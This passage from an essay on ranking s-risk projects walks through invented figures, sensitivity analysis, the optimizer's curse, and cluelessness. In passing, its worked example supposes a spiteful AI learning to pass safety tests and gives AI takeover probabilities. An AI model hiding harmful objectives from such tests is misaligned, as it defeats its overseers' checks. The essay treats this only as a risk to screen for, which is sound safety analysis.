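Each factor should also assume that the earlier steps have gone well. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to lead in AI. The careful company has a 45% chance of adopting the tests, but they would prevent only 10 millionths there because its AI is unlikely to be spiteful anyway. The careless company has a 5% chance of adopting them, and they would prevent 90. The average chance of adoption is 25% and the average effect is 50, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5. The correct figure is

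0.5 × 0.45 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 90 = 4.5.

The averages overstate the benefit almost threefold because the company that needs the tests most is the least likely to use them. The right entry for "effect if adopted" would be 18 (4.5 ÷ 0.25). Rethink Priorities warned that its 2023 model could miss this kind of link between quantities.

An average effect can also depend mostly on an unlikely outcome. The 50 in the first column might come from a 90% chance of preventing 5 and a 10% chance of preventing 455, in which case the less likely outcome would account for over 90% of the project's expected value. A funder who dislikes such gambles may not want to rank projects by expected value alone.

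### Mistakes that distort the totals

Norm advocacy's total of 3.8 already includes the risk that AI comes soon, since it has only 0.5 in the short column because most campaigns would finish too late. An adviser who cuts the total by 40% because there is a 40% chance that AI comes soon would count that risk twice. The total would fall to about 2.3, well below field building. Rethink Priorities avoids a similar error by telling users to leave extinction out of their adjustments for AI, since its model handles extinction separately.

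A project may have several paths to the same result, and their probabilities usually can't be added. Suppose a developer has a 25% chance of adopting the tests voluntarily and a 20% chance of having to adopt them because of a new law. If the two are independent, the chance of adoption is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8, or 40%, rather than the 45% you get by adding. If the law would pass only where developers already use the tests, the chance is only 25%. With six independent paths at 20% each, the chance is about 74%, while adding gives an impossible 120%.

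Averaging ratios can make either of two projects look better, depending on which project's effect is the divisor. In the worked example, screening is 12 times as good as norm advocacy in the short scenario, equally good in the medium one, and a tenth as good in the long one. With weights of 40/40/20, these ratios average about 5.2 in favour of screening. If the funder instead divides norm advocacy's effect by screening's, the ratios average about 2.4 in favour of norm advocacy. The funder should add up each project's weighted effects and then compare the totals, which are 4.2 for screening and 3.8 for norm advocacy.

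The last common mistake is to adjust only one option for the size of the future. An adviser might multiply the value of screening by 1,000 because AI could create a thousand times as many minds, yet leave the value of norm advocacy unchanged. If norms shape how people treat those minds, norm advocacy would matter a thousand times as much too. The size of the future belongs in W, which multiplies every project's effect in a scenario equally.

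If each person has less influence over a larger future, as Baumann (2019) suggests in *Thoughts on longtermism*, f falls for every project. The funder should lower f further for projects that help only a fixed group, such as animals on Earth's farms, because that group's share of the total shrinks as the future grows.

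## Find the assumptions that change the ranking

With weights of 40/40/20, screening AI training for spiteful objectives scores 4.2, norm advocacy 3.8 and field building 3.6. These scores come from invented figures, and in a real comparison most of the inputs would be guesses. So the funder needs to know how wrong each guess would have to be before another project ranked first.

Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions and seeing what happens to the result. You can change one assumption and hold the rest fixed (one-way analysis) or change two together (two-way analysis). A simulation, like the one in Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, varies every uncertain input at once.

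### Why break-even values are more useful than ranges

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) tests an imaginary project called Willow, whose benefits to society exceed its costs by £582,000. If equipment costs 40% more than forecast, the surplus falls to £432,000. The British government can't tell from this range whether the project is safe to approve.

The Treasury also calculates a switching value, its term for a break-even value. Willow's surplus would disappear if its initial investment rose from £2 million to £2.582 million. An official may not know what probability to give each possible cost, but can probably judge whether a 29% overrun is believable.

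HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising its spending, suggests asking when another option would become better than the preferred one and when the preferred option would do more harm than good. The funder should ask both questions about screening.

Ranges can also hide which project is better. Screening is far better with Adviser A's timeline weights, scoring 4.9 to norm advocacy's 2.5, but norm advocacy is far better with Adviser B's, scoring 5.1 to screening's 3.5. A funder who saw only each project's range might conclude that the two are about equally good, because the ranges overlap.

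*Deterministic, Threshold and Scenario Analyses*, a set of teaching slides, notes that calculating a break-even value doesn't show how plausible that value is. The funder still has to judge that, but it is easier to judge whether the true value is above or below, say, 37% than to estimate its full distribution.

### Timeline weights and stakes

Let s be the weight of the short scenario. If the medium scenario keeps its 40%, the long one gets 0.6 − s. The totals are then

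screening: 6s + 4 × 0.4 + 1 × (0.6 − s) = 2.2 + 5s

norm advocacy: 0.5s + 4 × 0.4 + 10 × (0.6 − s) = 7.6 − 9.5s

They are equal when 14.5s = 5.4, so screening is better when s is above about 37%. The funder's current figure is 40%, which leaves a margin of less than three percentage points.

The funder can also express this as trust in the advisers. Screening stays ahead of norm advocacy as long as Adviser A gets more than 40% of the trust, compared with 50% now. Someone who thinks Adviser B is slightly more reliable might well give A less than 40%, and so rank norm advocacy above screening.

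The stakes have a break-even value too. Suppose the weights are 20/40/40, where norm advocacy leads by 5.7 to 3.2. Let W be the short scenario's stakes, with the other two still at 1. Screening wins if

1.2W + 2 > 0.1W + 5.6,

which requires W to be more than 3.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 3.3. So a funder who thinks AI will probably come late could still choose screening if an early arrival would be more than 3.3 times as bad.

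That is a strong assumption. The earlier estimate put the short scenario's stakes at only 1.2 times the medium scenario's. Assuming that AI takeover causes more suffering wouldn't raise this ratio enough, because takeover has a 30% chance in the example's short scenario and a 20% chance in its medium one. Even if takeover caused almost all the suffering, the ratio would only approach 1.5. To get above 3.3, the funder would need a reason to think that takeover, or something equally bad, is more than three times as likely if AI comes early.

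The ranking is just as sensitive to the estimates in the cells. Under the original weights, screening loses its lead if its short-scenario effect falls from 6 to below 5. This would happen if the leading developer's chance of adopting the tests were under about 21% instead of 25%, and nobody can forecast a company's decision that precisely.

### A small chance of doing harm

The table already subtracts some harms, such as a spiteful AI learning to pass the tests, but the funder may have missed others. For example, the researchers would have to describe the training set-ups that produce spite, and a cruel person could copy them.

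Let b be the chance that the work backfires in some way the table leaves out, and let h be the harm it then does, as a multiple of the good it was meant to do. If the intended good is G, the expected value is

(1 − b) × G − b × h × G = G × [1 − b(1 + h)].

Screening loses its lead over norm advocacy when 4.2 × [1 − b(1 + h)] falls to 3.8. It becomes harmful in expectation when b is above 1 ÷ (1 + h). The table gives both break-even values of b for several invented levels of harm, assuming that norm advocacy has no such hidden risk.

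| Harm as a multiple of the intended good (h) | Screening loses its lead if b is above | Screening is harmful if b is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.09% | 1% |

A near miss could cause far more suffering than the work would otherwise have prevented, perhaps 100 times as much. If so, a one-in-a-thousand chance of backfiring is enough to put norm advocacy ahead. The funder can't measure a probability that small, and may have no basis for assigning one at all.

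For comparison, moving 20 percentage points from the short scenario to the long one reduces screening's total by 24%. A 4% chance of backfire has the same effect at h = 5, as does a chance of about 1 in 400 at h = 100. In this example, a small doubt about whether the work helps or harms matters as much as a large shift in timelines. A high enough chance of backfire could also make screening harmful on balance, whereas changing the scenario weights could only make it a poor choice, because its effect is positive in all three scenarios.

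This wouldn't hold if the possible harm were small. At h = 1, the chance of backfire would have to be 12% to have the same effect as the timeline shift. If screening and norm advocacy have the same b and h, the risk of backfire shrinks both totals by the same factor, so their order stays the same until both turn negative together. If screening scored twice as much as norm advocacy, it could stay ahead with a backfire chance of up to about 8% at h = 5.

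Some projects could reduce or increase suffering, depending on which danger turns out to be real. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on ways AI could go badly, gives the example of restricting access to advanced AI, which limits misuse but concentrates power. Suppose such a restriction prevents 10 units of suffering if misuse is the main danger and adds 15 if concentrated power is. With these invented figures, the restriction reduces expected suffering only if the chance that misuse is the main danger is above 60%. Improving an AI timeline may not help the funder estimate that chance.

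### Change several assumptions at once

One-way analysis can make a ranking look more robust than it is. If the short scenario's weight drops from 40% to 38% and the long one's rises to 22%, screening still leads norm advocacy, 4.10 to 3.99. If the weights stay the same but screening has a 1% chance of backfiring at h = 5, screening leads 3.95 to 3.80. With both changes, however, norm advocacy leads 3.99 to 3.85.

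Testing only the short scenario's weight can also lead a funder to drop a project that would rank first under other weights. With the medium scenario fixed at 40%, field building never comes first, whatever weight the funder gives the short scenario. But with weights of 20/70/10, it scores 4.3, ahead of screening at 4.1 and norm advocacy at 3.9.

These gaps grow with the number of inputs. The possible values of three inputs form a cube, with the best guesses at its centre. Changing one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where several guesses are badly wrong together. With ten inputs, this method leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, according to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), and the funder's model has more than ten.

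Analysts can also miss sudden changes in the ranking if they test too few values. Many test a low and a high value of each input and draw the results as bars in a tornado diagram. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) states that such diagrams can't detect nonlinear effects. For example, a seven-year training programme does nothing if its closing date is in year 3 or year 6, but it might be the best option if the date is in year 8. Someone who tested only years 3 and 6 would wrongly conclude that the date doesn't matter. Testing more than two values would reveal the change.

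A simulation can test combinations of extreme inputs. Its most useful result would be how often each project comes first, and by how much, but someone has to choose a distribution for every input. If the computer draws Adviser A's share of the trust evenly from 0% to 100%, screening comes first in 60% of runs. If it draws the share evenly from 0% to 50%, screening comes first in only 20%. These percentages mostly reflect the choice of distribution, so the funder should calculate the break-even values first and then use a simulation to look for dangerous combinations.

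### Inputs that move together

Many simulations, including Rethink Priorities' 2023 one, draw each input separately even though some may be closely linked. *Characterization and Valuation of the Uncertainty of Calibrated Parameters*, a study of a bowel cancer model, found a correlation of −0.958 between two inputs that determine when growths first appear. A simulation that drew those two separately would mostly produce pairs that fit the data badly.

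The link that matters most for the funder is between early arrival and fast takeoff. In the earlier invented forecast, a fast takeoff had a 50% chance overall but a 75% chance if AI came early (30 percentage points out of 40). Suppose screening averts 3 millionths of baseline suffering in the short scenario if takeoff is fast, because developers have no time to act on a failed test, and 15 millionths if it is slow. The correct average is

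0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 15 = 6,

the figure in the funder's table. A simulation that drew takeoff speed separately would give slow takeoff a 50% chance even in the short scenario. The average would then be 9, and screening's total would rise from 4.2 to 5.4.

The error also lowers the break-even weight on the short scenario, above which screening beats norm advocacy, from 37% to 31%. A funder who gives that scenario a weight of 34% would choose screening because of a flaw in the simulation. The fix is to draw the timeline scenario first and then draw takeoff speed from the probabilities for that scenario. Adoption, the chance of backfire and the stakes may also depend on the scenario.

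### The project at the top is probably overrated

Even if every estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest one will usually be too high. A project can rank first because it is good or because someone overestimated it, and choosing the top project selects for both. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). A reader of *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about their work, recalled a similar problem with building contracts, where the lowest bidder has very likely underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job.

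Suppose three projects are equally good, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The top estimate will be about 0.85 units too high on average. With 30 projects it will be about 2 units too high, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The funder has three projects, with a gap of 0.6 between first and last. If the three were equally good, errors would still make the highest estimate too high and the lowest too low, on average putting them about 1.7 standard deviations of the error apart. Errors with a standard deviation of only 0.35 would therefore be enough to produce the funder's gap. Estimates of how much suffering a project will avert in the far future are surely less accurate than that.

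Real differences between projects reduce the problem, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. After correcting a simulation error in 2007, they reported that when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. With that spacing, the best option ranks first in 73% of cases.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, the adjustment towards a prior that Dickens's model makes. The adjusted estimate is

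a × estimate + (1 − a) × prior mean

where a = 1 ÷ (1 + error variance ÷ prior variance).

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The prior variance measures how much projects really differ, and the error variance measures how far estimates tend to fall from the true values.

Suppose the funder's prior mean is 2 for all three projects. The estimate for screening is speculative, with an error variance equal to the prior variance, so a is 0.5. The funder has better evidence on field building, with an error variance a quarter of the prior variance, so a is 0.8. These inputs are invented. The adjusted totals are

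screening: 0.5 × 4.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.1

field building: 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.28

Field building now ranks above screening. If norm advocacy is as speculative as screening, its score falls to 2.9, and field building moves from last place to first.

A simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, shows how much adjusting for estimation error can matter. It compared 15 well-studied charities with 15 speculative ones that were equally good on average but had estimation errors four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Comparing the top charity of each type and choosing the one with the higher estimate was right only about 30% of the time, but about 75% of the time after shrinkage.

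Shrinkage reorders projects only when their estimates differ in reliability. If all three of the funder's estimates had the same error variance and the same prior, every total would move towards 2 by the same proportion and screening would stay first. The funder should then expect less from screening but still choose it.

The correction is also hard to apply outside a simulation. As titotal points out, nobody sees a charity's true effect, so nobody knows how much of the spread in estimates comes from error. Estimates may also share an error, which reduces the curse. If the funder overestimated how much AI companies listen to outsiders, several projects would look too good at once. For the same error, an estimate needs less shrinkage when the true effects of that type of project vary more, and the effects of work on s-risks may well vary enormously.

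So the funder should also find break-even values for the correction. With the same variances, screening goes back ahead of field building if the prior mean is above 2.6. With the prior mean at 2, field building leads only if its error variance is less than about 45% of the prior variance. A funder may doubt that the error is that small, because it's easy to count the researchers a programme trains but hard to say what they will achieve. The reversal is a good reason to examine screening more closely, but not to cancel it.

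### How much more information is worth

Before paying for more research, the funder can ask how much knowing the answer would improve their choice. *Intensive Case Finding and Isoniazid Preventative Therapy in HIV Infected Individuals*, an economic study of tuberculosis prevention, gives the basic condition that information is worth having only if it changes the best decision.

Suppose the funder could learn which timeline scenario is true before choosing. They would fund screening in the short scenario, field building in the medium one and norm advocacy in the long one. The expected total would be

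0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.4,

compared with 4.2 from choosing screening now. If every extra million does as much good as the first, the funder could spend up to 34% of the budget on this knowledge and still come out ahead.

No study can provide perfect knowledge. Suppose a more realistic one reports either "fast" or "slow" progress, with an 80% chance of reporting "fast" if the short scenario is true and a 40% chance otherwise. The funder would choose screening after a "fast" report and norm advocacy after a "slow" one, for an expected total of 4.84. The study adds 0.64, less than a third of the 2.2 that perfect knowledge adds. It would still be worth up to about 13% of the budget.

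Learning whether a project would backfire can be worth less or more than this, depending on the funder's other options. The table gives the best expected total in two invented cases. In the first, only screening has a hidden 10% chance of backfiring at h = 5. In the second, all three projects have that risk, independently of one another and of the timeline.

| | Choosing now | After learning the timeline scenario | After learning which projects would backfire |
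|---|---|---|---|
| Only screening might backfire | 3.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| All three might backfire | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

If only screening is risky, the funder can avoid the risk by choosing norm advocacy, so finding out whether screening is safe adds about 0.4, while learning the timeline adds about 1.2. But if every project might backfire, the funder has no safe alternative, and learning which ones would backfire adds about 2.5, nearly three times as much as learning the timeline.

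The second case is probably closer to the truth, since every option on the funder's list has a plausible way to do harm. Many well-funded groups already publish forecasts of AI progress, while very few people study whether s-risk projects might increase suffering. So a small funder would probably learn more per dollar by paying critics to look for ways the leading project could backfire than by commissioning another timeline forecast. The money would be wasted, though, if the critics found nothing that would change the decision and could only say that harm is possible, which the funder already knows.

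## Choose when effects cannot be estimated

Every total so far uses probabilities that somebody had to supply. The funder can calculate how likely a backfire must be before screening AI training loses its lead, but may have no evidence about whether the true probability is higher or lower. Some philosophers think anyone who tries to improve the far future is normally in this position. If so, more arithmetic won't produce a ranking, and the funder needs another way to choose.

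### Simple and complex cluelessness

If the funder meets an advocate on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, the meeting could delay a few people on their way home and lead one couple to conceive a different child, who grows up to be a dictator with advanced AI. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) uses a similar example, about helping an old lady across the road, to show that trivial acts have huge unforeseeable effects. These effects don't cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, the total will be about 80 units away from zero on average.

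Greaves thinks the funder can still ignore such effects. A meeting on Wednesday could lead to a dictator through an exactly matching chain of accidents, so the two possibilities cancel out when comparing expected values. She calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect better long-run effects from each of two options and no clear way to weigh those reasons. For example, giving out bednets against malaria saves children's lives, which changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

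A campaign to widen moral concern has the same structure, because it might lead people to treat digital minds better but also to create more of them. These arguments don't mirror each other as the two dictators do, so the funder can't just give each side a 50% chance, and Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require equal odds.

Equal probabilities also depend on how you divide the possibilities. If the two options are an s-risk and no s-risk, the chance of an s-risk is 50%. If you split s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones, there are four options and the chance rises to 75%. Greaves concedes that nobody has a general rule for when such reasoning is allowed, but thinks it clearly works in cases like the meeting. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make even choosing the day of the meeting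 a problem. The funder's harder choices are complex cases even if her distinction holds.

### How options can end up unranked

Suppose that $1 million of screening averts 6 units of suffering if it works and adds 10 if it backfires. If q is the chance of a backfire, the expected value is

(1 − q) × 6 − q × 10 = 6 − 16q.

The 4.2 in the worked example would be right if q were about 11%. But suppose q could be anything from 0% to 50%, and the evidence doesn't favor any figure in that range. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected value could then be anything from −2 to +6. Taking the midpoint, +2, would assume that q is 25%, and the funder has no more reason to believe 25% than 10% or 45%.

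We can represent this state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines such sets with the maximality rule, under which one option is preferable to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Screening is better than doing nothing if q is below 37.5% and worse if q is above it. So neither option ranks above the other, and the funder may choose either.

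Being unranked is different from being equally good. If screening and doing nothing were equally good, any small improvement to screening would make it better than doing nothing. But a version that always averts one more unit, with an expected value between −1 and +7, is better than the original whatever q is and still doesn't rank above doing nothing.

Mogensen applies the maximality rule to two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for roughly $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience. He argues that a donor who follows the rule and cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. Tiny changes in the chance of human extinction could outweigh the lives saved, and nobody knows whether bednets raise or lower that chance.

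Mogensen can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must be spread so widely, and says his case rests largely on intuition. Lewis (2023) points out in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves treats sets of probabilities as an alternative to explore, while Mogensen recommends them more strongly.

The maximality rule can also lead to poor choices when the funder considers grants one at a time. Mogensen discusses a pair of bets, devised by the philosopher Adam Elga, that can be recast as grants. The first grant averts 15 units of suffering if misuse is the main danger from AI and adds 10 if concentrated power is. The second adds 10 units in the first case and averts 15 in the second. If the chance that misuse is the main danger could be anything from 10% to 90%, the rule lets the funder refuse each grant, even though making both is certain to avert 5 units. A funder who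 uses the rule should therefore apply it to whole packages of grants.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In these examples, the funder at least knows what could happen. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people haven't conceived of many of the futures that matter. He calls this unawareness. It differs from ordinary uncertainty because you can't assign a probability to an outcome you haven't thought of.

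The field's history makes this plausible. People who funded alignment research before hearing about near misses had overlooked a way the research could increase suffering. They might have estimated every effect they considered perfectly and still been wrong about whether to fund it.

A simplified calculation shows how much the missing outcomes can matter. Suppose the outcomes the funder has listed have an 80% chance of covering what happens, and the project averts 4 units on average if they do. If something else happens, the average effect is x. The expected value is

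0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × x = 3.2 + 0.2x.

If x could be anywhere from −50 to +50, the total lies between −6.8 and +13.2. The project reduces expected suffering only if x is above −16, and that is hard to know about outcomes nobody has described.

DiGiovanni has since restated the argument as three premises in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*. The first, as set out in *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, is that to prefer one action for its consequences, you need grounds to expect that an idealised version of you, able to add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value. The second is that you can't have such grounds if your understanding of the consequences is too coarse. The third is that everyone's understanding is too coarse, for every pair of actions. It follows that no one is justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of all its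 consequences.

The third premise is the easiest to attack because it covers so much. *The Train to Arbitraryland* uses hypothetical cases to argue that the most radical reading of it is implausible, and objects that DiGiovanni doesn't specify who "we" are when he says what we aren't justified in preferring. If someone could press a button whose only effect was to stop a galaxy of torture, they would surely have a reason to press it. But this counterexample doesn't help the funder much, because real projects have many other effects, and the funder needs to know how closely screening or norm advocacy resembles the button.

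### Use a best guess anyway

The funder has to do something with the money, so one reply is that a rational funder settles on the most reasonable probability, by whatever means, and then chooses by expected value as before. Greaves allows that this may be the correct response.

A defender can add that a precise probability may still be fragile. The funder might put q at 15% today and expect a month of research to change that figure a lot. This would be a good reason to pay for the research, but the funder could still estimate q in the meantime.

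Two careful funders with the same evidence could choose 30% and 45%. Screening would then be worth +1.2 to one and −1.2 to the other, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Putting a wide distribution around each guess doesn't help, because someone has to choose its shape and average. *Should you go with your best guess?* disputes the arguments that rationality requires such precise beliefs.

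Choosing a set of probabilities is also partly arbitrary. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, yet under the maximality rule a single extreme probability can prevent a ranking. In the example, if the highest plausible value of q were 37% instead of 50%, screening would beat doing nothing under every probability in the set. So the funder should find out how well supported the highest values of q are. If the only argument for a 50% chance of backfire is that anything could happen, that argument deserves less weight than a specific account of how the backfire would happen.

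An AI safety researcher made a similar point in an online discussion of s-risks, using the example of a firefighter who keeps hosing a burning wall despite not knowing what might happen if the wall gets wet. The researcher thought that only a comparably clear and specific harm should outweigh a clear and specific benefit, and that studying what happens if an AI's objective flips easily meets this standard. The other participant replied that most AI safety work does involve specific harms, including trade-offs between one kind of s-risk and another.

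Each is right about some projects. Checking for sign errors has an obvious benefit and no equally obvious way to increase suffering. There are detailed arguments for and against moral circle expansion, so a best guess about it is worth much less.

### Rely on lock-in coming soon

The standard reply to cluelessness is that the funder only needs to predict effects until lock-in. AI timelines affect the argument mainly through this reply, and a small model shows how much this reply helps.

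Suppose a project makes it one percentage point likelier that the world ends up in lasting state X instead of lasting state Y. Each year before lock-in, there is a 5% chance that an unforeseen event reverses the project's influence, so that it favours Y. Each year therefore leaves 90% of the expected influence (95% − 5%). After three years 73% remains, and after thirty years only 4% does. (These figures are invented.)

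The funder also has to know which state is worse. Suppose Y could contain anything from 200 units less suffering than X to 600 units more. One percentage point is then worth between −2 and +6 units. The project is worth between −1.5 and +4.4 units if lock-in comes in year 3, and between about −0.1 and +0.3 if it comes in year 30.

A short timeline makes the project matter about 17 times as much, but the funder still can't tell whether the project does good or harm. A shorter timeline leaves fewer events to predict before lock-in, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what happens afterwards.

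The reply works best where one lasting state is clearly worse than another. DiGiovanni mentions work to avoid training AI systems with goals that would lead them to create vast suffering, which may not require predicting many events far ahead. It is much harder to say whether a world run by the United States would contain less suffering than one run by an international authority. DiGiovanni also warns that the world might drift towards a bad lasting state, leaving the funder no single event to target.

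### Leave future people better placed to decide

A funder who can't judge the risks could support people who will know more later. One grantmaker wrote that whenever he looked into an AI-related project, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good, so he ended up funding almost nothing but knowledge and the training of new people. The Center for Reducing Suffering emphasizes building capacity for a similar reason.

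DiGiovanni notes that the funder must still predict what would help future people reduce s-risks, rather than hinder them or enable someone to increase the suffering. Research on spiteful AI, for example, could also help a cruel developer. DiGiovanni thinks norms against actions that risk immense suffering are a better candidate, since they affect what people want to do with their knowledge.

Future people also need time to learn something useful before lock-in. If lock-in is three years away, they will mostly be the people making the decisions now, and they may know only a little more. If it is thirty years away, they could know far more, but the funder will find it harder to influence their values. They will still have to guess what happens after lock-in, though perhaps with better evidence about whether digital minds can suffer. Longer timelines therefore strengthen this reply and weaken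 the reply from lock-in.

### Bracket the effects nobody can judge

Clifton, Kollin and co-authors (2025) proposed a way to choose without judging every long-run effect. The funder sets aside, or "brackets", the effects they are clueless about and chooses by the rest. If a project clearly helps today's animals but might help or harm digital minds, the funder would support it for the sake of the animals.

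Bracketing matches how most people make decisions, but it can lead to inconsistent choices when the funder brackets different effects in different comparisons. In this invented example, positive numbers are units of suffering averted.

| Project | Effect on beings alive today | Effect on future minds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | anywhere from −5 to +15 |
| C | 1 | 10 |

Nobody can tell whether A or B is better for future minds, so the funder brackets those effects and prefers A to B, by 3 to 2. The funder prefers B to C for the same reason, by 2 to 1. But C is certain to do more than A for future minds, so the funder counts those effects, and C beats A by 11 to 3. The funder therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone with these preferences who would pay a little to switch to a preferred project could pay three times and end up with the project they started with.

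The advice can also depend on how the funder groups the effects. Suppose a project helps people today by 1 unit. At one AI company, it could avert or add up to 10 units of suffering. At a rival company, it has the opposite effect, plus 3 units of suffering. If the funder considers the companies separately, the effect at each is unknown, so the funder brackets both and counts only the 1 unit of benefit. If the funder considers them together, the project is certain to add 3 units of suffering across the two companies, so it does 2 units of net harm.

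Bracketing would be consistent if the funder fixed the groups in advance and left out the same ones in every comparison. But then the funder would choose A over C, ignoring 10 units that C is known to avert. The funder would also need a good reason to group effects by person, by place or by date, since each grouping could lead to a different choice.

### What different decision rules would choose

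A funder who rejects bracketing can count all the effects and change how they treat risk. The next table uses the worked example's best guesses for screening, norm advocacy and field building, and adds an invented range for the chance of backfire.

| Project | Effect if it works | Effect if it backfires | Plausible chance of backfire | Expected value at the best guess | Lowest plausible expected value |
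|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening AI training | 6 | −10 | 0–50% | 4.2 | −2 |
| Norm advocacy | 5 | −3 | 0–40% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Field building | 4 | −1 | 0–50% | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Someone who maximises expected value with a best guess chooses screening. Someone who dislikes bets with unknown probabilities (ambiguity aversion) might compare the projects' lowest plausible expected values and choose norm advocacy. The maximality rule permits any of the three projects but rules out doing nothing, because norm advocacy is better than nothing under every probability. If unforeseen outcomes pushed every project's lowest plausible expected value below zero, the rule would also permit doing nothing.

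Ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets whose chances are known, is common. Mogensen describes Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they expect fewer than 30 black balls and the second that they expect more than 30, so no single probability explains both.

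One very cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest plausible expected value is highest. Mogensen objects that this rule makes people act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, and can even require them to pay to avoid free information.

A funder who wants to avoid the worst case has to consider how bad the world would be without the project. Suppose the worst possible world contains 100 units of suffering. If all three projects work in that world and backfire only in milder ones, screening is best because it cuts the suffering to 94 units. If they could backfire in the worst world, screening could raise the total to 110, so doing nothing would be safest, followed by field building, with a worst case of 101.

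Clatterbuck distinguishes this from a third attitude, the wish not to waste money or make things worse. A project that reduced the worst world's 100 units of suffering to 94, but might increase a mild world's from 10 to 20, would appeal to someone who fears the worst world. It would worry someone who mainly fears that their own donation will do harm.

Her team at Rethink Priorities applied all three attitudes to projects against global catastrophes. Riskier projects quickly became harmful on balance once the model included an aversion to ambiguity or to making no difference. They also looked bad under some forms of worst-case aversion if the chance of backfire was high enough. Some safer projects did well under every attitude.

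Among projects against pandemics, she considers protective equipment and air filtration fairly safe by all these standards. Searching for dangerous new viruses is much riskier, because the results could reach the wrong people. She tentatively puts AI governance and evaluations on the safer side, and considers a pause in AI development somewhat riskier because it might let malicious developers get ahead.

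Clatterbuck also points out that the worst case may be a long and miserable future instead of extinction, as a downside-focused funder would see it. She finds effects easier to predict when an action leaves the underlying causes alone, such as giving a hospital masks, than when it changes a country's politics. By that standard, screening is probably more predictable than norm advocacy, contrary to the table's invented ranges. A funder averse to ambiguity would need to examine those ranges before choosing.

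In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) consider similar choices about AI suffering. They describe worst-case aversion, expected value and ambiguity aversion, but rank their own proposals by four other criteria: how much suffering risk a proposal removes without causing other harm, how concrete it is, whether it fits what people currently know, and whether it is feasible. Their first proposal is not to build conscious AI intentionally, perhaps with a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to do so. Their second is research, including tests for consciousness, and their third is public education.

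A funder who wants to avoid the worst case would probably also put the moratorium first. In the future that Fernandez and colleagues consider worst, AI is conscious but society believes it isn't. Someone averse to ambiguity might prefer the tests, which would reduce ignorance about whether AI can suffer. The case for the moratorium also relies on Fernandez and colleagues' judgement that developers are very unlikely to create conscious AI by accident. If that is wrong, much of the danger would remain even with a ban on deliberate attempts. The funder can't rank the proposals by expected value because nobody has the necessary numbers.

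### The case for reducing suffering now

Some people conclude that they should help beings who are suffering today. A commenter on *How does diversification follow?*, a response to the unawareness argument, looks for a small area where they can predict the effects of their actions, and therefore does mostly short-term work. Clatterbuck reports that animal welfare did well by every standard her team tried, because campaigns such as those to free hens from cages have a high chance of helping a very large number of animals.

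Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that leading arguments fail to show that AI systems are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He adds that doubts about such speculative threats may make problems like poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive to work on. These doubts concern how likely the danger is, so they would lower the estimated stakes even for a funder who trusts precise probabilities.

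Cluelessness alone doesn't favour near-term work. Freeing hens from cages also has long-run effects, such as on whether people later care about digital minds, and nobody can be sure those effects are good. Under the maximality rule, a hen campaign could therefore be unranked against doing nothing, as screening is. Mogensen makes the same point about bednets.

The funder can prefer the hens because of uncertainty only by bracketing the distant effects or giving them less weight. A funder who brackets everything after lock-in would stop funding s-risk work almost entirely, since nearly all the suffering it is meant to prevent comes later. A funder who brackets only the effects they can't judge might still support work against spiteful AI, if they are confident that a world ruled by such an AI would be worse.

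Short timelines weaken the near-term case when benefits take years to arrive. If companies promise to free their hens by year 8 but AI transforms farming in year 3, the funder can no longer predict how many hens the promise will help. Relief that arrives within a year or two has the same immediate benefits whether AI comes early or late.

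## Divide money and effort, between interventions and over time

With weights of 40/40/20, the three projects have totals of 4.2, 3.8 and 3.6 millionths of baseline suffering averted per $1 million. A funder with $3 million who accepts these totals would give all of it to screening AI training for spiteful objectives, which averts 12.6 millionths. Dividing the money equally between screening, norm advocacy and field building averts 11.6. If every extra million does as much good as the last, the funder always gains by moving a dollar to the top project. Splitting the money would make the result more predictable, but predictability doesn't count towards expected value.

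### Diminishing returns justify a split

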